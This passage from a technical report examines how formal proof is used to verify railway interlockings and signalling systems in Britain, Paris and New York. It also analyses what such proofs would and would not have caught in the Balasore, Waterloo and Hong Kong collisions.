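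Taylor and colleagues say that the work grows linearly with complexity instead of exploding. This is true if complexity means the number of transitions, but not necessarily if it means the size of the station. Project Z has about a third more routes than project X but ten times as many transitions. Each "if" can double the number of paths through a piece of code, so ten independent ones in a row give 1,024 paths. Iliasov and colleagues found that the most heavily branching code was a better guide to a project's difficulty than the number of routes or points. A common cause of heavy branching is swinging overlaps that set off further swinging overlaps. Exponential growth can still happen, but it now depends on how engineers write the data, which they can control.

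The developers report that the prover fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the small proofs that should succeed. For project X, that rate allows up to 60 false alarms, which would take an engineer about two working days to dismiss at 15 minutes each. For project Z, 619 false alarms would take around four weeks. False alarms could also make real errors harder to notice. If project X's data contained three real errors, 95% of the alarms could be false, and an engineer who has already dismissed fifty may check the rest less carefully.

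The real burden is probably much smaller, because the rate is an upper limit and one weakness in the prover may cause many failures that an engineer can dismiss together. SYSTRA's *SafeCap*, a product page from the engineering company that helped develop the tool, says the whole process takes a couple of days, including the setup and a written commentary. But the rate covers only true statements that the prover fails to prove. An invariant that is too strict for the way engineers write their data causes further alarms, because the statements it generates are false.

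### What the checks found

By 2021, SafeCap had checked 26 British interlockings from several suppliers, six in trials and 20 in live commercial projects. Taylor and colleagues report that the tool found all 14 known errors in the first five trials. Two were real mistakes that other checks had already caught, and either could have let points move under a train. The SafeCap team had planted the other 12, which are weaker evidence because the team knew which principles the tool could check. SYSTRA adds that trials on data not in service also revealed errors that nobody involved had known about.

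Iliasov and colleagues sort the reported violations into four categories. One is plain errors, which the designer must correct, and another is false alarms. The other two require more judgement.

*Vulnerabilities* are places where the data is safe only because of something elsewhere. In one case, the data could command a set of points without testing that the routes over them were free. This was safe because it could happen only if a different set of points disagreed with a locked overlap, and other rules prevented that. An engineer who later changed those rules would have been unlikely to notice the connection. Alterations introduced the errors at both Stockley and Milton Keynes, so finding a vulnerability may be as valuable as finding an error.

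Vulnerabilities also arise at the boundaries between interlockings. In some data, one interlocking set routes at its neighbour's request without making any checks of its own. SafeCap reported violations because it could not prove that the checks had been made. The arrangement was safe as long as the neighbour made them first. If the neighbour's data had omitted them, SafeCap would presumably have reported the same violations for this interlocking, so an engineer must read the data on both sides to tell a harmless case from a dangerous one.

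*Intended violations* are deliberate exceptions. For example, engineers may leave out the locking between opposing routes in a siding with no passenger trains, or allow a train to enter an occupied platform so that it can couple to another. Someone who knows the station has to confirm each exception.

Iliasov and colleagues do not say how many violations fell into each category, so the published results show that SafeCap can find serious errors in real data, but not how often the existing checks miss such errors.

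The proofs are automatic, but a formal methods expert sometimes adjusts the invariants for a project, and a signalling engineer interprets the results. It can be tempting to adjust an invariant to remove false alarms, but doing so could also hide a real error. The Swedish engineers faced the same temptation when a proof failed. Taylor and colleagues would rather change the data than the invariants. Faster processors have removed the reason for indirect tests, and an explicit test before every command to move points would now take little processing time and be much easier to prove safe.

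### Signalling principles in place of collisions

None of SafeCap's invariants is about collisions. Iliasov and colleagues call a proof that trains cannot collide "almost hopeless", for reasons unrelated to computing power. They point out that some drivers pass red signals, some trains share a platform, a signal conveys only a little information, a driver can read it only over a short distance, and trains brake at different rates. A proof would have to assume all these problems away, or it would fail because collisions are possible.

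The Danish researchers could make such assumptions for their new lines, but most SSI lines carry many types of train, whose drivers respond to coloured lights.

SafeCap therefore proves that the data obeys the signalling principles. The claim that trains are safe also depends on the belief that obeying those principles keeps the risk acceptable, which rests on expert review, risk assessment and long experience of running trains. European rules on railway risk allow this reasoning as risk acceptance by applying a code of practice.

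This division of labour is sensible because the principles concern trains and track, so experience from mechanical and relay signalling still applies. The test specification used at Stockley carried over less well because it depended on how relay interlockings were built.

The weak point is the list of principles. SafeCap had 29 invariants in 2019 and 55 two years later, so the earlier version could have passed data that the later one would reject. Network Rail's *Streatham TVC789 Data Error* (2017) shows how specialised a missing principle can be. At Streatham, one approach to a junction led from a 60 mph line onto a 20 mph line. For trains on that approach only, the signal should have stayed red until the train came close, to make the driver slow down. The data used a stored flag to switch this control off for other approaches. In May 2016, the flag was still on from the previous train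 when one arrived from the fast line, so the control did not apply. Free-to-move checks would not have found this error, because the points were not at fault. An invariant could have caught it, but only one written for this type of signal control.

The documents that engineers work from can be wrong too. Network Rail's *Control Table Error* (2018) describes control tables that omitted a track section from one signal's overlap. Nobody noticed the omission during checking, data design or testing, and a signaller found it after the equipment had entered service. A tool that compared the data with the control tables would have missed the error, because both had the same omission. SafeCap compares the data with the track plan, so it might have caught the error if the plan was right and an invariant covered that overlap.

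### The safety case, and whether SafeCap can replace manual checks

In the 2022 account by Iliasov and colleagues, SafeCap is an advisory tool. Engineers still carry out all the manual checks and tests, so the railway is no worse off if SafeCap misses an error. If SafeCap replaced some of those checks, an error it missed could reach the working railway. The developers regard replacing checks as a significant change under European rules, which would require a full *safety case*, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

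Two of the main hazards they identify are that the tool might misread the site data and that it might fail to report a violation. The second is plausible because one prover had wrongly accepted a formula for Hoorn-Kersenboogerd. Taylor and colleagues note that a separate program can quickly re-check a finished proof. This would guard against mistakes in the prover but not against a misreading of the data, since the proof would then be correct but about the wrong program.

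The developers argue separately that each invariant expresses the right principle. They trace each one to a clause in a railway standard, and they draw a diagram of the dependencies where one principle relies on others.

The argument also holds only under certain conditions on the track. Iliasov and colleagues list three, and indicate that there are more:

- Engineers must install the trackside equipment as the signalling plans show.
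- They must wire the interlocking's inputs and outputs to match the functions that the data assigns to them.
- If the plans show several sets of points as always moving together, the wiring must make them do so.

The last condition matters because the data may use a shortcut when sets of points move together: the interlocking tests only the last sub-route that locks any of them and treats the others as free. If one set could move independently, the proof would no longer describe the real junction. Separate safety cases have to cover the wiring, which has caused accidents such as the Clapham collision in 1988.

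There is a strong commercial reason to finish SafeCap's safety case. In 2019, Iliasov and Taylor estimated that the advisory service would save 5 to 10% of costs by reducing rework, compared with 30 to 50% if the tool could take over some checking and testing. Iliasov, Laibinis and Romanovsky report in *The SafeCap trajectory* (2023) that it has been used on many commercial projects. But SYSTRA's undated product page still describes the safety case as planned, and there seems to be no public statement from 2025 or 2026 that SafeCap is allowed to replace manual checks. The suppliers that prepare the data would make that decision. As far as the public record shows, people still check and test British site data after SafeCap has proved it.

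## Paris metro: accepting a proof in place of tests

When Iliasov and colleagues described SafeCap, British engineers still used it as an advisory tool alongside all their usual checks. RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, had already gone further. On four of its lines, the safety case for the interlocking includes a proof in place of tests that engineers would otherwise have run.

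### Why RATP wanted proofs

RATP's confidence in proof came from a different kind of system, the train-protection software that limits a train's speed and brakes it if necessary. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that the first such software in Paris passed its validation tests in the late 1980s but then behaved unsafely in track trials. A few experts analysed the code mathematically, without tools, and found dangerous faults that the tests had missed. The number of faults varies from 10 to about 20 across RATP's own presentations.

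For the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, RATP made its supplier use the *B method*, in which engineers refine a specification into code and prove each step. The resulting proof is probably the best known in the railway industry, but it covers the software that keeps trains apart and within the speed limit, which is separate from the interlocking.

RATP could not repeat the approach for its interlockings. Bonvoisin (2017) explains in the slides for *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* that the B language was too far from signalling engineers' usual skills, and that no supplier built computer interlockings with it. Dmitrieva (2014) adds in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* that RATP may legally only encourage formal proof, because requiring a formal method would favour the few suppliers that used one.

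RATP therefore commissioned tools from Prover Technology that could prove properties of finished software, however the supplier had written it. Thales, which supplied the new interlockings, could keep designing them as Petri nets, diagrams that represent a system's state by tokens moving between places. After the Ebilock study, Eriksson had recommended the opposite approach, which was to plan for verification from the start.

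### The trial on line 3bis

In *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008) proved that the interlocking of line 3bis, a short line where the system was already in service, allowed no derailments or collisions. They restated the two properties in terms of the interlocking's inputs and outputs, then translated them into the prover's language. They also added features to the prover so that its proofs could replace testing when RATP qualified an interlocking for SIL 4. They considered intensive testing very safe but very expensive.

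Ter Beek and colleagues date the evaluation to 2009, when RATP ran the proof alongside conventional testing. Interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12 followed, with proofs dating from 2009 to 2013, according to Bonvoisin's slides. Thales carried out the proof for line 1. RATP's safety laboratory then verified it with help from the French company ClearSy, according to ClearSy's *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems*.

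The trial showed that engineers could prove both properties for a real interlocking whose software had not been designed for proof. Ter Beek and colleagues do not say whether the proof and the tests found different faults, though that comparison would have been the most useful result of running both.

RATP's cost figures are for proofs of finished software in general. Bonvoisin reports that the first proof for a project costs about as much as conventional validation, largely because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's methods. Proving later versions is much cheaper because the engineers can re-run the proof after each change. Overall, replacing validation tests with proof reduced the validation work by roughly 25%. Bonvoisin also reports that whenever RATP applied its own version of the method, it found dangerous faults that earlier validation had missed. The examples are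 from train-control software, and Bonvoisin doesn't say how many faults there were or how severe they were. RATP also had a stake in the success of tools it had commissioned, so an outside estimate would be more convincing.

### From the software to a checked proof

A proof that replaces tests needs stronger support than one that supplements them, because no later test may reveal its mistakes. Dmitrieva describes how RATP's tools provide this support:

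1. Two different translators convert the software, the safety properties and a model of the surroundings into a simple modelling language.
2. Two different programs, called expanders, break the results down into formulas with only yes/no variables.
3. A prover shows that the two versions always behave in the same way.
4. The prover then tries to prove the safety properties, using SAT solving and k-induction.
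5. For both tasks, the prover writes out its proof, and a separate program checks it.

Each link catches some errors and lets others through.

| Link | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Two translations, compared by proof | A mistake in one translator or expander | The same misreading of the supplier's language in both |
| Model of trains and equipment | False alarms from events that cannot happen | Real events that the model wrongly excludes |
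| Safety properties | Violations of the listed rules | A danger that no rule covers, or a rule that is too weak |
| Prover | Behaviour that violates a property | A violation that a bug in the prover hides |
| Proof checker | An invalid step in the prover's reasoning | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

The checker can be much simpler than the prover, because it only has to confirm that each step follows the rules, while the prover has to find the steps. If a bug in one prover caused the disagreement over Hoorn-Kersenboogerd, such a checker should have exposed it. If the cause was a mistake in preparing the input, comparing two translations might have exposed it.

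Duplication protects less against a wrong property or a wrong model of the surroundings, because people decide what the property and the model should contain. The tools also start from the application software and its data, so other evidence has to cover the low-level software and the hardware.

One of Dmitrieva's examples shows how delicate the choice of a property can be. A train approaches a signal, and a set of points lies beyond it. The first version of the rule forbids any command to the points while the approach to the signal is occupied:

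$$\text{approach occupied} \to \neg\,\text{command left} \land \neg\,\text{command right}$$

This is too strict. If a train is waiting at a red signal and the points lie the wrong way for it, the interlocking could never move them. The second version applies only if the signal is green or a timer is running:

$$\text{approach occupied} \land (\text{green} \lor \text{timer running}) \to \neg\,\text{command left} \land \neg\,\text{command right}$$

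The timer presumably keeps the route locked for a while after the signal returns to red, in case the train can't stop. A proof of this rule shows that the points stay still until the timer runs out, but not that the timer runs for long enough, which depends on how quickly trains brake.

### Choosing the environment assumptions

The engineers could rely less on assumptions by proving more detailed properties. Dmitrieva explains that a requirement taken from the software's own specification needs no model of the surroundings, but someone must then show by other means that the detailed requirements together make the system safe. A property such as the one about the points relates more directly to safety, but needs a rather complex model of how trains move and how equipment responds. The model must also allow for faults. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded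 modes*, a chapter on the work of Thales and RATP, covers degraded operation as well as normal running.

Every assumption excludes some behaviour from the proof, so an assumption that is too strong can hide a danger. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, warn engineers to watch for implicit assumptions and to distrust a proof that finishes too fast. They probably give the second warning because anything can be proved quickly from contradictory assumptions.

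The same tutorial describes a way to test assumptions. RATP wanted to prove properties of train-tracking software for track layouts in general, so its engineers replaced the layout with a list of constraints, such as that each set of points belongs to a single track section. They then compared the list with the actual data for lines 1 and 5, and proved some of the constraints from others. The comparison exposes any constraint that is false for those lines, and if a real layout satisfies the whole list, the constraints can't contradict one another. But it works only for assumptions about things that engineers have already recorded, such as track layouts, and not for assumptions about how a driver will react to a red signal.

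### Why the data needs its own proof

The British and Dutch engineers proved each station's program separately, so every proof included the site data. Siemens, which used the B method for its train-control software, instead proved one generic program and then added the data for each stretch of line. This avoids repeating the main proof, but the proof holds only if the data meets certain conditions.

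*Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, describes about 300 such conditions for a metro line in San Juan, Puerto Rico. One requires each set of points in a control area to have exactly one default position, chosen from three permitted values. If the data for one set of points were missing, the generic proof would still be correct but would not apply to that area.

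Siemens extracted the data from the finished program rather than from the original design tables, so the check would also find mistakes made while converting the tables into code. The theorem prover had not been designed for large tables of actual values. It could not handle about 80 of the 300 conditions, often because it ran out of memory, and checking those by hand took about a month of work. ProB, a model checker from the University of Düsseldorf, checked all 300 in a few minutes. Siemens then used ProB for the automation of Paris line 1, where it again replaced about a month of work.

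Accounts differ on whether ProB also found something that people had missed. Ter Beek and colleagues write that in a first test with deliberately corrupted data, ProB found four errors where three were expected, and that it revealed at least one real defect that manual review had missed. University of Düsseldorf's *Siemens Data Validation with ProB* also reports four errors, in the San Juan data, but says Siemens had already found exactly those four by hand. Siemens had not told the researchers about any errors, and at first they suspected a bug in their own tool. If both accounts describe the same test, Siemens already knew about the supposedly unexpected error. The evidence that ProB matches careful manual checking in far less time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds more errors.

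RATP has its own data checker, OVADO, which it has used for the train-control systems of lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. Bonvoisin explains that each earlier project had its own checking program, and that these programs became very difficult to maintain. With OVADO, engineers write the rules separately in the B language, so they can change a rule without changing the program. Ter Beek and colleagues add that several projects run a second, independent tool to check the results of the first.

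Such tools check the data only against rules. If a surveyor records a plausible but wrong position for a signal, the data may satisfy every rule, so someone still has to compare the data with the track.

### Flushing: a gap between the signal and the detector

A proof of interlocking software does not cover how accurate the program's inputs are, how quickly they arrive, or what drivers do. ClearSy tried to prove that a whole system was safe, taking these into account, for the modernisation of New York's Flushing line. The line was getting *communications-based train control* (CBTC), in which computers on the trains and beside the track exchange positions and permissions by radio.

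*New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes the argument that each train always has a protection zone within which its own brakes can keep it. The zones never overlap, and all the points inside them are locked. To prove this, the team needed assumptions about brakes, wheels, radio messages, drivers and the interlocking. They collected these in a plain-English "book of assumptions" that also states who can confirm each one.

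The cancellation of a route shows how the method works. A signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching. The signal turns red immediately, but the interlocking keeps the route locked for a delay $T$. The team assumed that a driver who can see the red signal stops within a time $T_s$ and a distance $D_s$. They also assumed that $T$ is longer than $T_s$, that the signal becomes visible at a distance greater than $D_s$, and that a train beyond the signal prevents the route from unlocking. There are two cases:

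- If the train is not yet in sight of the signal at the moment of cancellation, it stops within $D_s$ of the point where the signal comes into view, so it never reaches the signal.
- If the signal is already in sight, the train stops within $T_s$, while the route is still locked. If it has stopped before the signal, it has not entered the route. If it has stopped beyond the signal, the detector keeps the route locked.

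The logic is correct, but two of the assumptions are slightly wrong on a real railway. The detector's section begins a little beyond the signal, and drivers lose sight of the signal a little before they reach it. If a train stops between these two positions, its driver can't see the signal and the detector doesn't report the train. If the signaller then cancels the route, the interlocking unlocks the points when the delay runs out. The driver, who has not seen the signal change, could then drive onto them. Engineers can prevent this by starting the detector's section very close to the signal.

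The team found this danger through the system-level proof, and only because they wrote down where detection begins and where visibility ends, then compared both with reality. The prover itself would have accepted the false assumptions. A proof of the interlocking's program could not have revealed the danger, because the program responds correctly to the detector's output.

Some assumptions needed a specialist's judgement. The train computers measure speed partly from an axle that has brakes but no motor, and the proof assumes that this axle never turns faster than the train is moving. This can fail if a train slows sharply on a slippery rail while the axle is turning fast, but the specialists judged such cases unrealistic. Sabatier and Burdy point out that if accidents must happen less than once in a billion hours, the failure of any single assumption must be at least as rare. The proof therefore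 doesn't remove the need to estimate probabilities.

About half of the effort went into finding the argument with the designers in ordinary language, about a third into writing and proving the formal models, and the remaining sixth into documents and proofreading. The team also had to limit what they analysed. They assumed that the interlocking applies the delay after a cancellation and did not examine the relay circuits that produce it, so they would have missed a wiring error that bypassed the delay in some situations.

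### Octys: how late a detector may report

In 2016 RATP commissioned a similar proof for Octys, its own standard for CBTC. Octys lets RATP buy the train computers, trackside computers and other parts from different suppliers, and add them to a line that keeps its existing interlocking. Every part could meet its specification and the whole system could still be unsafe, in which case RATP would probably be responsible. Bonvoisin adds that experts had settled some safety constraints without documenting their reasons, because the suppliers wanted to protect trade secrets.

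Comptier, Déharbe and colleagues found an unstated condition in a function meant to reduce delays (*Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, 2017). A faulty track detector reports its section as occupied, which is safe but stops traffic. Octys therefore also reports whether the section is occupied, using the positions that trains send by radio. The interlocking treats the section as free if either source reports it free. The section appears occupied only when both sources report it occupied, so the interlocking has to wait for the slower one. The detector alone takes about 0.2 seconds, but the radio messages and calculations take longer.

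This matters when a train moves from one section to the next. The interlocking must register the second section as occupied before it registers the first as free. Otherwise both sections briefly register as free, and the interlocking may unlock points that the train has not yet crossed.

Suppose the front of the train enters the second section at time zero. The interlocking sees that section as occupied by $T_{\max}$ at the latest. The rear leaves the first section once the train has travelled its own length, and the interlocking sees that section as free at least $T_{\min}$ later. In the worst case, the train is as short and as fast as possible, so the condition is

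$$T_{\max} - T_{\min} \le \frac{\text{minimum train length}}{\text{maximum speed}}$$

With round numbers of 75 metres for the train's length and 20 metres per second for its speed, the right-hand side is 3.75 seconds. The ordinary delay of 0.2 seconds is far below that, which explains why nobody had needed to state the condition before. The paper's formula is correct, but the sentence introducing the condition reverses the inequality.

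Octys met the condition, but the specifications included neither the condition nor the reasoning behind it. A future supplier with slower equipment, or a line with shorter trains, could have violated it without anyone noticing. The interlocking's software would have been unchanged, and any proof of that software would still have been valid.

Cancelling a route caused a different problem. A signal turns red both when a signaller cancels the route and when a train passes the signal. The trackside computer has only an approximate position for each train, a few seconds out of date, so it may be unable to distinguish the two cases. Braking at once would often stop trains for no reason, but doing nothing could let a train enter a route that is about to unlock. The solution is to wait, but brake early enough for the train to stop before the route unlocks. The proof also gives suppliers the longest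 permissible wait.

Comptier and colleagues sorted their assumptions by the source of their justification. Most were already requirements in the specifications. Others were implicit, and an authority in the relevant field had to confirm them. The rest were new claims about the system, which the team had to prove separately. To check that the formal models matched the informal argument, they removed assumptions that the argument depended on and confirmed that the proof then failed. If a requirement marked as safety-critical was not used in the proof, they asked the designers what it was for, since either the requirement was unnecessary or the proof was incomplete.

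The result holds only if the proof's assumptions do. ClearSy's *Formal Proof Process for the Safety of a Signaling System* describes a second phase, in which the team checks that suppliers and operating procedures satisfy every assumption. RATP also hoped to use the assumptions about each computer as properties for its software proofs, but had not yet done so in 2017. The Octys proof also assumes that the existing interlocking is safe without CBTC, which needs separate evidence.

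### A return to relays

RATP has since moved away from the computer interlockings it first proved. According to Bonvoisin's slides, the computers would last 20 years at most, the software tied RATP to one supplier, and many relay installations would remain in use for years anyway. RATP therefore developed a new generation of interlockings, called PHPI, with modern relays made from standard electronic parts.

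The first one was due to enter service at the end of 2016 with conventional verification, and RATP planned to use formal proof from 2019. Ter Beek and colleagues list safety verification of the PHPI family with Systerel's prover between 2024 and 2026. RATP had to adapt its tools to read relay circuit diagrams, but the method of proving a finished design still applied. Because the proof covers only safety, RATP still uses real equipment on a test bench to test whether the interlocking does its job.

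## Balasore, Waterloo and Hong Kong: what a proof of the logic would and would not have caught

The engineers who studied the Flushing line found the gap between signal and detector before anyone was hurt. On three other railways, an assumption about wiring or data was false and trains collided. Official investigators explained each collision in enough detail to work out what a proof would have had to cover, but three cases are too few to show how often such failures happen.

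The table draws on an abstract published by India's Commission of Railway Safety (2026), on RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) and on the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing on MTR* (2019) by EMSD, the government department that regulates Hong Kong's railways.

| | Balasore, June 2023 | London Waterloo, August 2017 | Tsuen Wan line, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
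| Indicated by the signalling | Crossover leads to the main line | All ends of a set of points are at normal | No conflict between two trains |
| True on the track | Crossover leads to an occupied loop line | Two of the three ends lie halfway | Both trains are entering the same crossover |
| Source of the difference | Altered wiring | Temporary wires that nobody recorded | Protection data missing after a standby computer took over |

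The first two accidents involve the same kind of assumption. An interlocking has no direct view of the rails. It relies on *detection* circuits, which should carry current only when the points have reached a position and locked there. For a signal that needs the points at normal, let $G$ mean that the signal is green, $D_N$ that the interlocking detects the points at normal, and $N$ that they really are at normal. The safety argument has two steps:

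$$G \to D_N \qquad\qquad D_N \to N$$

The first step concerns the interlocking's logic, and a prover can establish it. The second is an assumption about the environment. Together they imply that a green signal means the points are set correctly, but neither does alone.

### Balasore: a false indication from the crossover

On the evening of 2 June 2023, a freight train carrying iron ore was waiting on the loop line at Bahanaga Bazar, a station near Balasore in eastern India, so that the Coromandel Express could overtake it. The express had green signals for the main line and approached at 128 km/h. But the crossover between the two lines was set for the loop, so the express ran into the back of the freight train. Some of its derailed coaches hit the last two coaches of another express on the neighbouring track. NDTV (2023) reported more than 293 deaths and over 1,000 injuries.

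The Commission blames lapses in two alterations to the signalling circuits, one in the past and one made while staff were replacing the barrier at a level crossing. Business Standard, drawing on the full inquiry, reports that in 2015 the railway changed a wiring diagram but not the labels in the trackside box where the wires meet. In 2018, staff moved the circuit that detects the points to a different place in the box, and again did not label it properly. A technician who trusted the labels could then connect a wire to the wrong circuit. Frontline quotes the inquiry's finding that a "false feed" reached the interlocking's logic for the crossover.

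$D_N$ was therefore true while $N$ was false, and a proof that $G \to D_N$ could have been correct on the day of the accident. A railway official quoted in Railway Age's *Fatal IR Wreck Raises Serious Safety Questions* said before the inquiry that there was "no issue with the electronic interlocking system". If the official meant only that the logic responded correctly to its inputs, the published findings are consistent with that. The Commission's abstract doesn't mention formal verification, so it doesn't show whether anyone had proved this station's logic. SafeCap's proofs depend on correct wiring, among other conditions, and any similar proof at Balasore would have too.

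More cautious logic might still have helped. Points have a second detection circuit for the reverse position, and they can't be in both positions at once. The Commission recommended that if an interlocking detects both, it should block all signals over the points, register a fault and shut down. With $D_R$ for the reverse indication and $R$ for points that really are at reverse, the property to prove becomes

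$$G \to D_N \land \neg D_R$$

The assumption also changes, to $R \to D_R$, which means that whenever the points are at reverse, the reverse circuit reports it. A green signal then implies that the points are not at reverse, even if a false feed has switched on the normal indication. If crossover 17's reverse circuit was working, this rule would have kept the signal at red. The recommendation suggests that both indications were on at Balasore, but the abstract doesn't confirm this.

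A committee of railway officials and manufacturers' experts examined the proposal and revised the standard detection circuit instead. In August 2024, India's railways received instructions to adopt the new circuit everywhere. The committee rejected a related proposal, to block the command from reverse to normal whenever the relay already shows normal, because it would have caused other problems. Model checking suits such decisions because engineers can add a proposed rule to the model and search for the situations it makes worse.

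### Waterloo: four wires that turned "and" into "or"

The rule about contradictory indications would not have prevented the collision at Waterloo, because the indications there did not contradict each other. Two ends of a set of points had stopped halfway, so their reverse circuit was correctly off, but their normal indication was falsely on.

The points, number 1524, have three ends, A, B and C, which should move together. The interlocking dates from 1990 and consists of relays, so its wiring is its logic. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ mean that the detector at each end reports normal. After an alteration in June 2017, one relay registered A and B together and another registered C:

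$$r_{AB} = a \land b \qquad\qquad r_C = c$$

A signal over the points needed both relays, so it could turn green only if all three ends were at normal. The alteration was safe, but it caused a problem for the *test desk*, a set of switches that imitated the trackside equipment so that engineers could test the interlocking without moving real points. Its designers had worked from earlier drawings, so it could now operate only the relay for A and B.

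On 13 August, a tester solved this by linking the two circuits. RAIB concludes that the tester probably fitted the four extra wires in person, without a drawing, a record or an independent check. When the test desk was disconnected, the wires stayed in place and changed the logic to

$$r_{AB} = r_C = (a \land b) \lor c$$

Whenever C was at normal, the interlocking now registered A and B at normal too, wherever they were. Trains ran safely throughout 14 August because all three ends happened to be at normal. During tests that night, engineers at the control centre commanded the points to reverse and back. C didn't move, because somebody had clamped it under a stationary engineering train. A and B went to reverse and started to return. As soon as they left the reverse position, C's detector made the interlocking register them at normal and cut the power to their motor.

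At 05:41 on 15 August, a passenger train left platform 11 on a green signal. The driver saw the points and braked, but the train hit the engineering train at 13 mph. RAIB commends the driver's action because drivers are not expected to check the points. Nobody was physically injured. Services were severely disrupted until the middle of the next day.

A prover could have found this fault easily if it had been given the wiring in the relay room. The usual property is that a green signal requires all three ends at normal, and the counterexample is $a$ and $b$ false with $c$ true. But tools for relay interlockings, such as those used in Stockholm and Paris, work from circuit diagrams, and these wires weren't on any diagram. A proof based on the drawings would have succeeded, but it would have rested on the false assumption that the drawings matched the equipment. RAIB's report doesn't mention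 formal verification, so it provides no evidence that anyone attempted such a proof.

The interlocking's drawings also had a larger gap, because they did not show the 664 wires that connected it to the test desk and stayed attached while trains were running. RAIB considers it likely that the designers of the June alteration would have noticed its effect on the test desk if the drawings had shown those wires. In August 2016, Network Rail's project engineer had asked why no process kept the two designs compatible. The engineer says the answer was that the person in charge of testing was managing the wiring.

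The missing wires would also have weakened a later safeguard, the *wire count*, in which someone compares the number of wires on each terminal with the number on the drawings. The count played no part in the accident because it was not due until the end of the engineering work. However, it would have produced so many harmless discrepancies that a dangerous one would have been easy to miss.

The test plan required someone to disconnect the points electrically and clamp all three ends at normal, a precaution that would have worked regardless of the wiring. The risk register listed the "project team" as responsible, but nobody did it. Only end C was clamped, following a separate request about points under the engineering train.

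### Hong Kong: a standby computer without its conflict zones

A software fault caused the collision on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line, during a night-time trial with no passengers on board. The line was getting CBTC, the same type of radio-based train control as the Flushing line. Computers called *zone controllers* direct the trains and keep a table of *conflict zones*, which are places such as crossovers that only one train at a time may enter.

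Each area had three zone controllers. The second kept an identical copy of the first one's data and could take over immediately. The third was in *warm standby*, meaning that it received only some of the data, so that bad data that stopped the first two would not stop it as well. The active controller updated the third every 100 milliseconds but left out six kinds of data, including the table of conflict zones. When the third controller took over, it was supposed to rebuild that table from its stored description of the line and fresh information from the trackside equipment.

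The drill on 18 March 2019 simulated a failure of the first two computers with 34 trains on the line. The third took over, but because of a programming error made in July 2017, the routine that should have rebuilt the conflict zones didn't run. The third computer therefore had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central station, and it allowed one train to leave over the crossover at 31 km/h while another entered at 19 km/h. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency button too late to avoid a collision. Both drivers went to hospital and were discharged the same day. The South China Morning Post reported a two-day breakdown of service between Central and the next station, Admiralty.

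EMSD's report does not mention formal proof. But a proof of the logic had a better chance of preventing this accident than the other two, because the fault was in the program.

The wording of the property would have mattered a great deal. An obvious choice is that for every conflict zone in the computer's table, at most one train has permission to enter. This was true even as the two trains converged, because the crossover was not in the table. It is the same trap as a requirement about a relay that can never switch on. The property must instead cover every conflict zone on the track plan. Proving it requires an invariant about whichever computer $K$ is in control:

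$$\text{active}(K) \to Z_{\text{track}} \subseteq Z_K$$

Here $Z_{\text{track}}$ is the set of conflict zones on the track plan and $Z_K$ is the set in the computer's table. The full invariant would add that each entry lists every train with permission to enter that zone. Granting or withdrawing permission should preserve the invariant. The takeover violates it in the faulty code, because the third computer becomes active with an incomplete table. A prover that checked the takeover would have reported the failure.

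Such a proof would have had to include the takeover as a step, because a proof about a single computer could assume that the table was complete. It would also have had to examine the actual code, because the intended design did rebuild the table. The property to be proved would have had to come from the track plan, not the development documents, which listed some kinds of data that the third computer would not receive but did not mention the conflict zones.

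Engineers would also have to use the model to prove that the third computer can rebuild the table correctly from the information it has, including when a train has permission from the old computer to enter a crossover it hasn't reached. Zone controllers calculate with positions and speeds as well as yes/no values, so this is harder than proving an ordinary interlocking, and nobody has shown whether the tools of 2019 could have handled this program.

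A simpler safeguard would have been to prevent the third computer from taking control until its table was complete. In a blog summary of the findings of the operator's own panel, Tang (2019) lists the lack of such a check as one of three errors in the software change. Proving that the check works would be much easier than proving that the table can always be rebuilt. But a failed rebuild would then leave no computer to run the trains, which is the situation the third computer was meant to prevent.

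Ordinary simulation could have found the error too. After the accident, investigators ran the same software in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto and reproduced the collision. Neither the factory tests nor the site tests before the accident had included a full simulation of conflicting routes after a double failure. According to a former railway chairman quoted by the South China Morning Post, the operator, MTR, blamed the supplier, Thales, for not simulating this scenario, and Thales replied that nobody had told it to.

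Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who advised EMSD, pointed out that simulations are only as good as the situations people imagine when they assess the risks. A proof relies less on imagination, but someone still has to think to include the takeover in the model.

### Control of changes

All three collisions followed a change: a new level-crossing barrier, four wires added for a test, and an edit to a program. A proof applies only to the version the engineers analysed. After a software change they can rerun the proof, as RATP does, but after a wiring change a new proof is reliable only if the new drawing is accurate. Most of the investigators' recommendations therefore concern how people make and check changes.

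The Commission recommends that staff test the existing circuits against the drawings before starting work. This would have been valuable at Balasore, where the labels had been wrong for years, because even a careful alteration can go wrong if it starts from false records. The work should then follow an approved circuit diagram, with an officer present, and a separate team should test the result before the equipment returns to use. In extracts published by Frontline, the inquiry criticises the railway for leaving many alterations to the discretion of supervisors on site.

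At Waterloo, adequate rules already existed. For a fix that lasted one shift, the tester could have used registered test wires, which someone has to count and remove before trains run again. For a longer fix, the tester should have filed a written log so that signalling designers could design and check a modification, including the removal of the wires if necessary. Another tester had made a similar modification at other points and had filed a log as a reminder to remove the wires.

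Many of these rules date from the inquiry into the Clapham collision, in which a loose wire caused a false signal and 35 people died. RAIB is concerned that the lessons are fading as people who remember Clapham retire. It recommended better training in the reasons for the procedures, and closer attention to whether staff follow them. In *RAIB Report*, a letter from Britain's rail regulator, Stewart (2022) lists all three recommendations as implemented. The letter confirms that the organisations acted, but does not show whether testers now behave differently under pressure.

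In Hong Kong, the independent safety assessor had too little influence. From October 2018, the assessor warned that weaknesses in the supplier's process could lead to unsafe incidents, and by February 2019 considered the likelihood unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor had been asked to judge whether the system was safe for passengers, not whether it was safe to test with trains. MTR later extended the assessor's role to cover these tests and promised to simulate more situations. EMSD also told MTR to "avoid over-reliance on the contractor".

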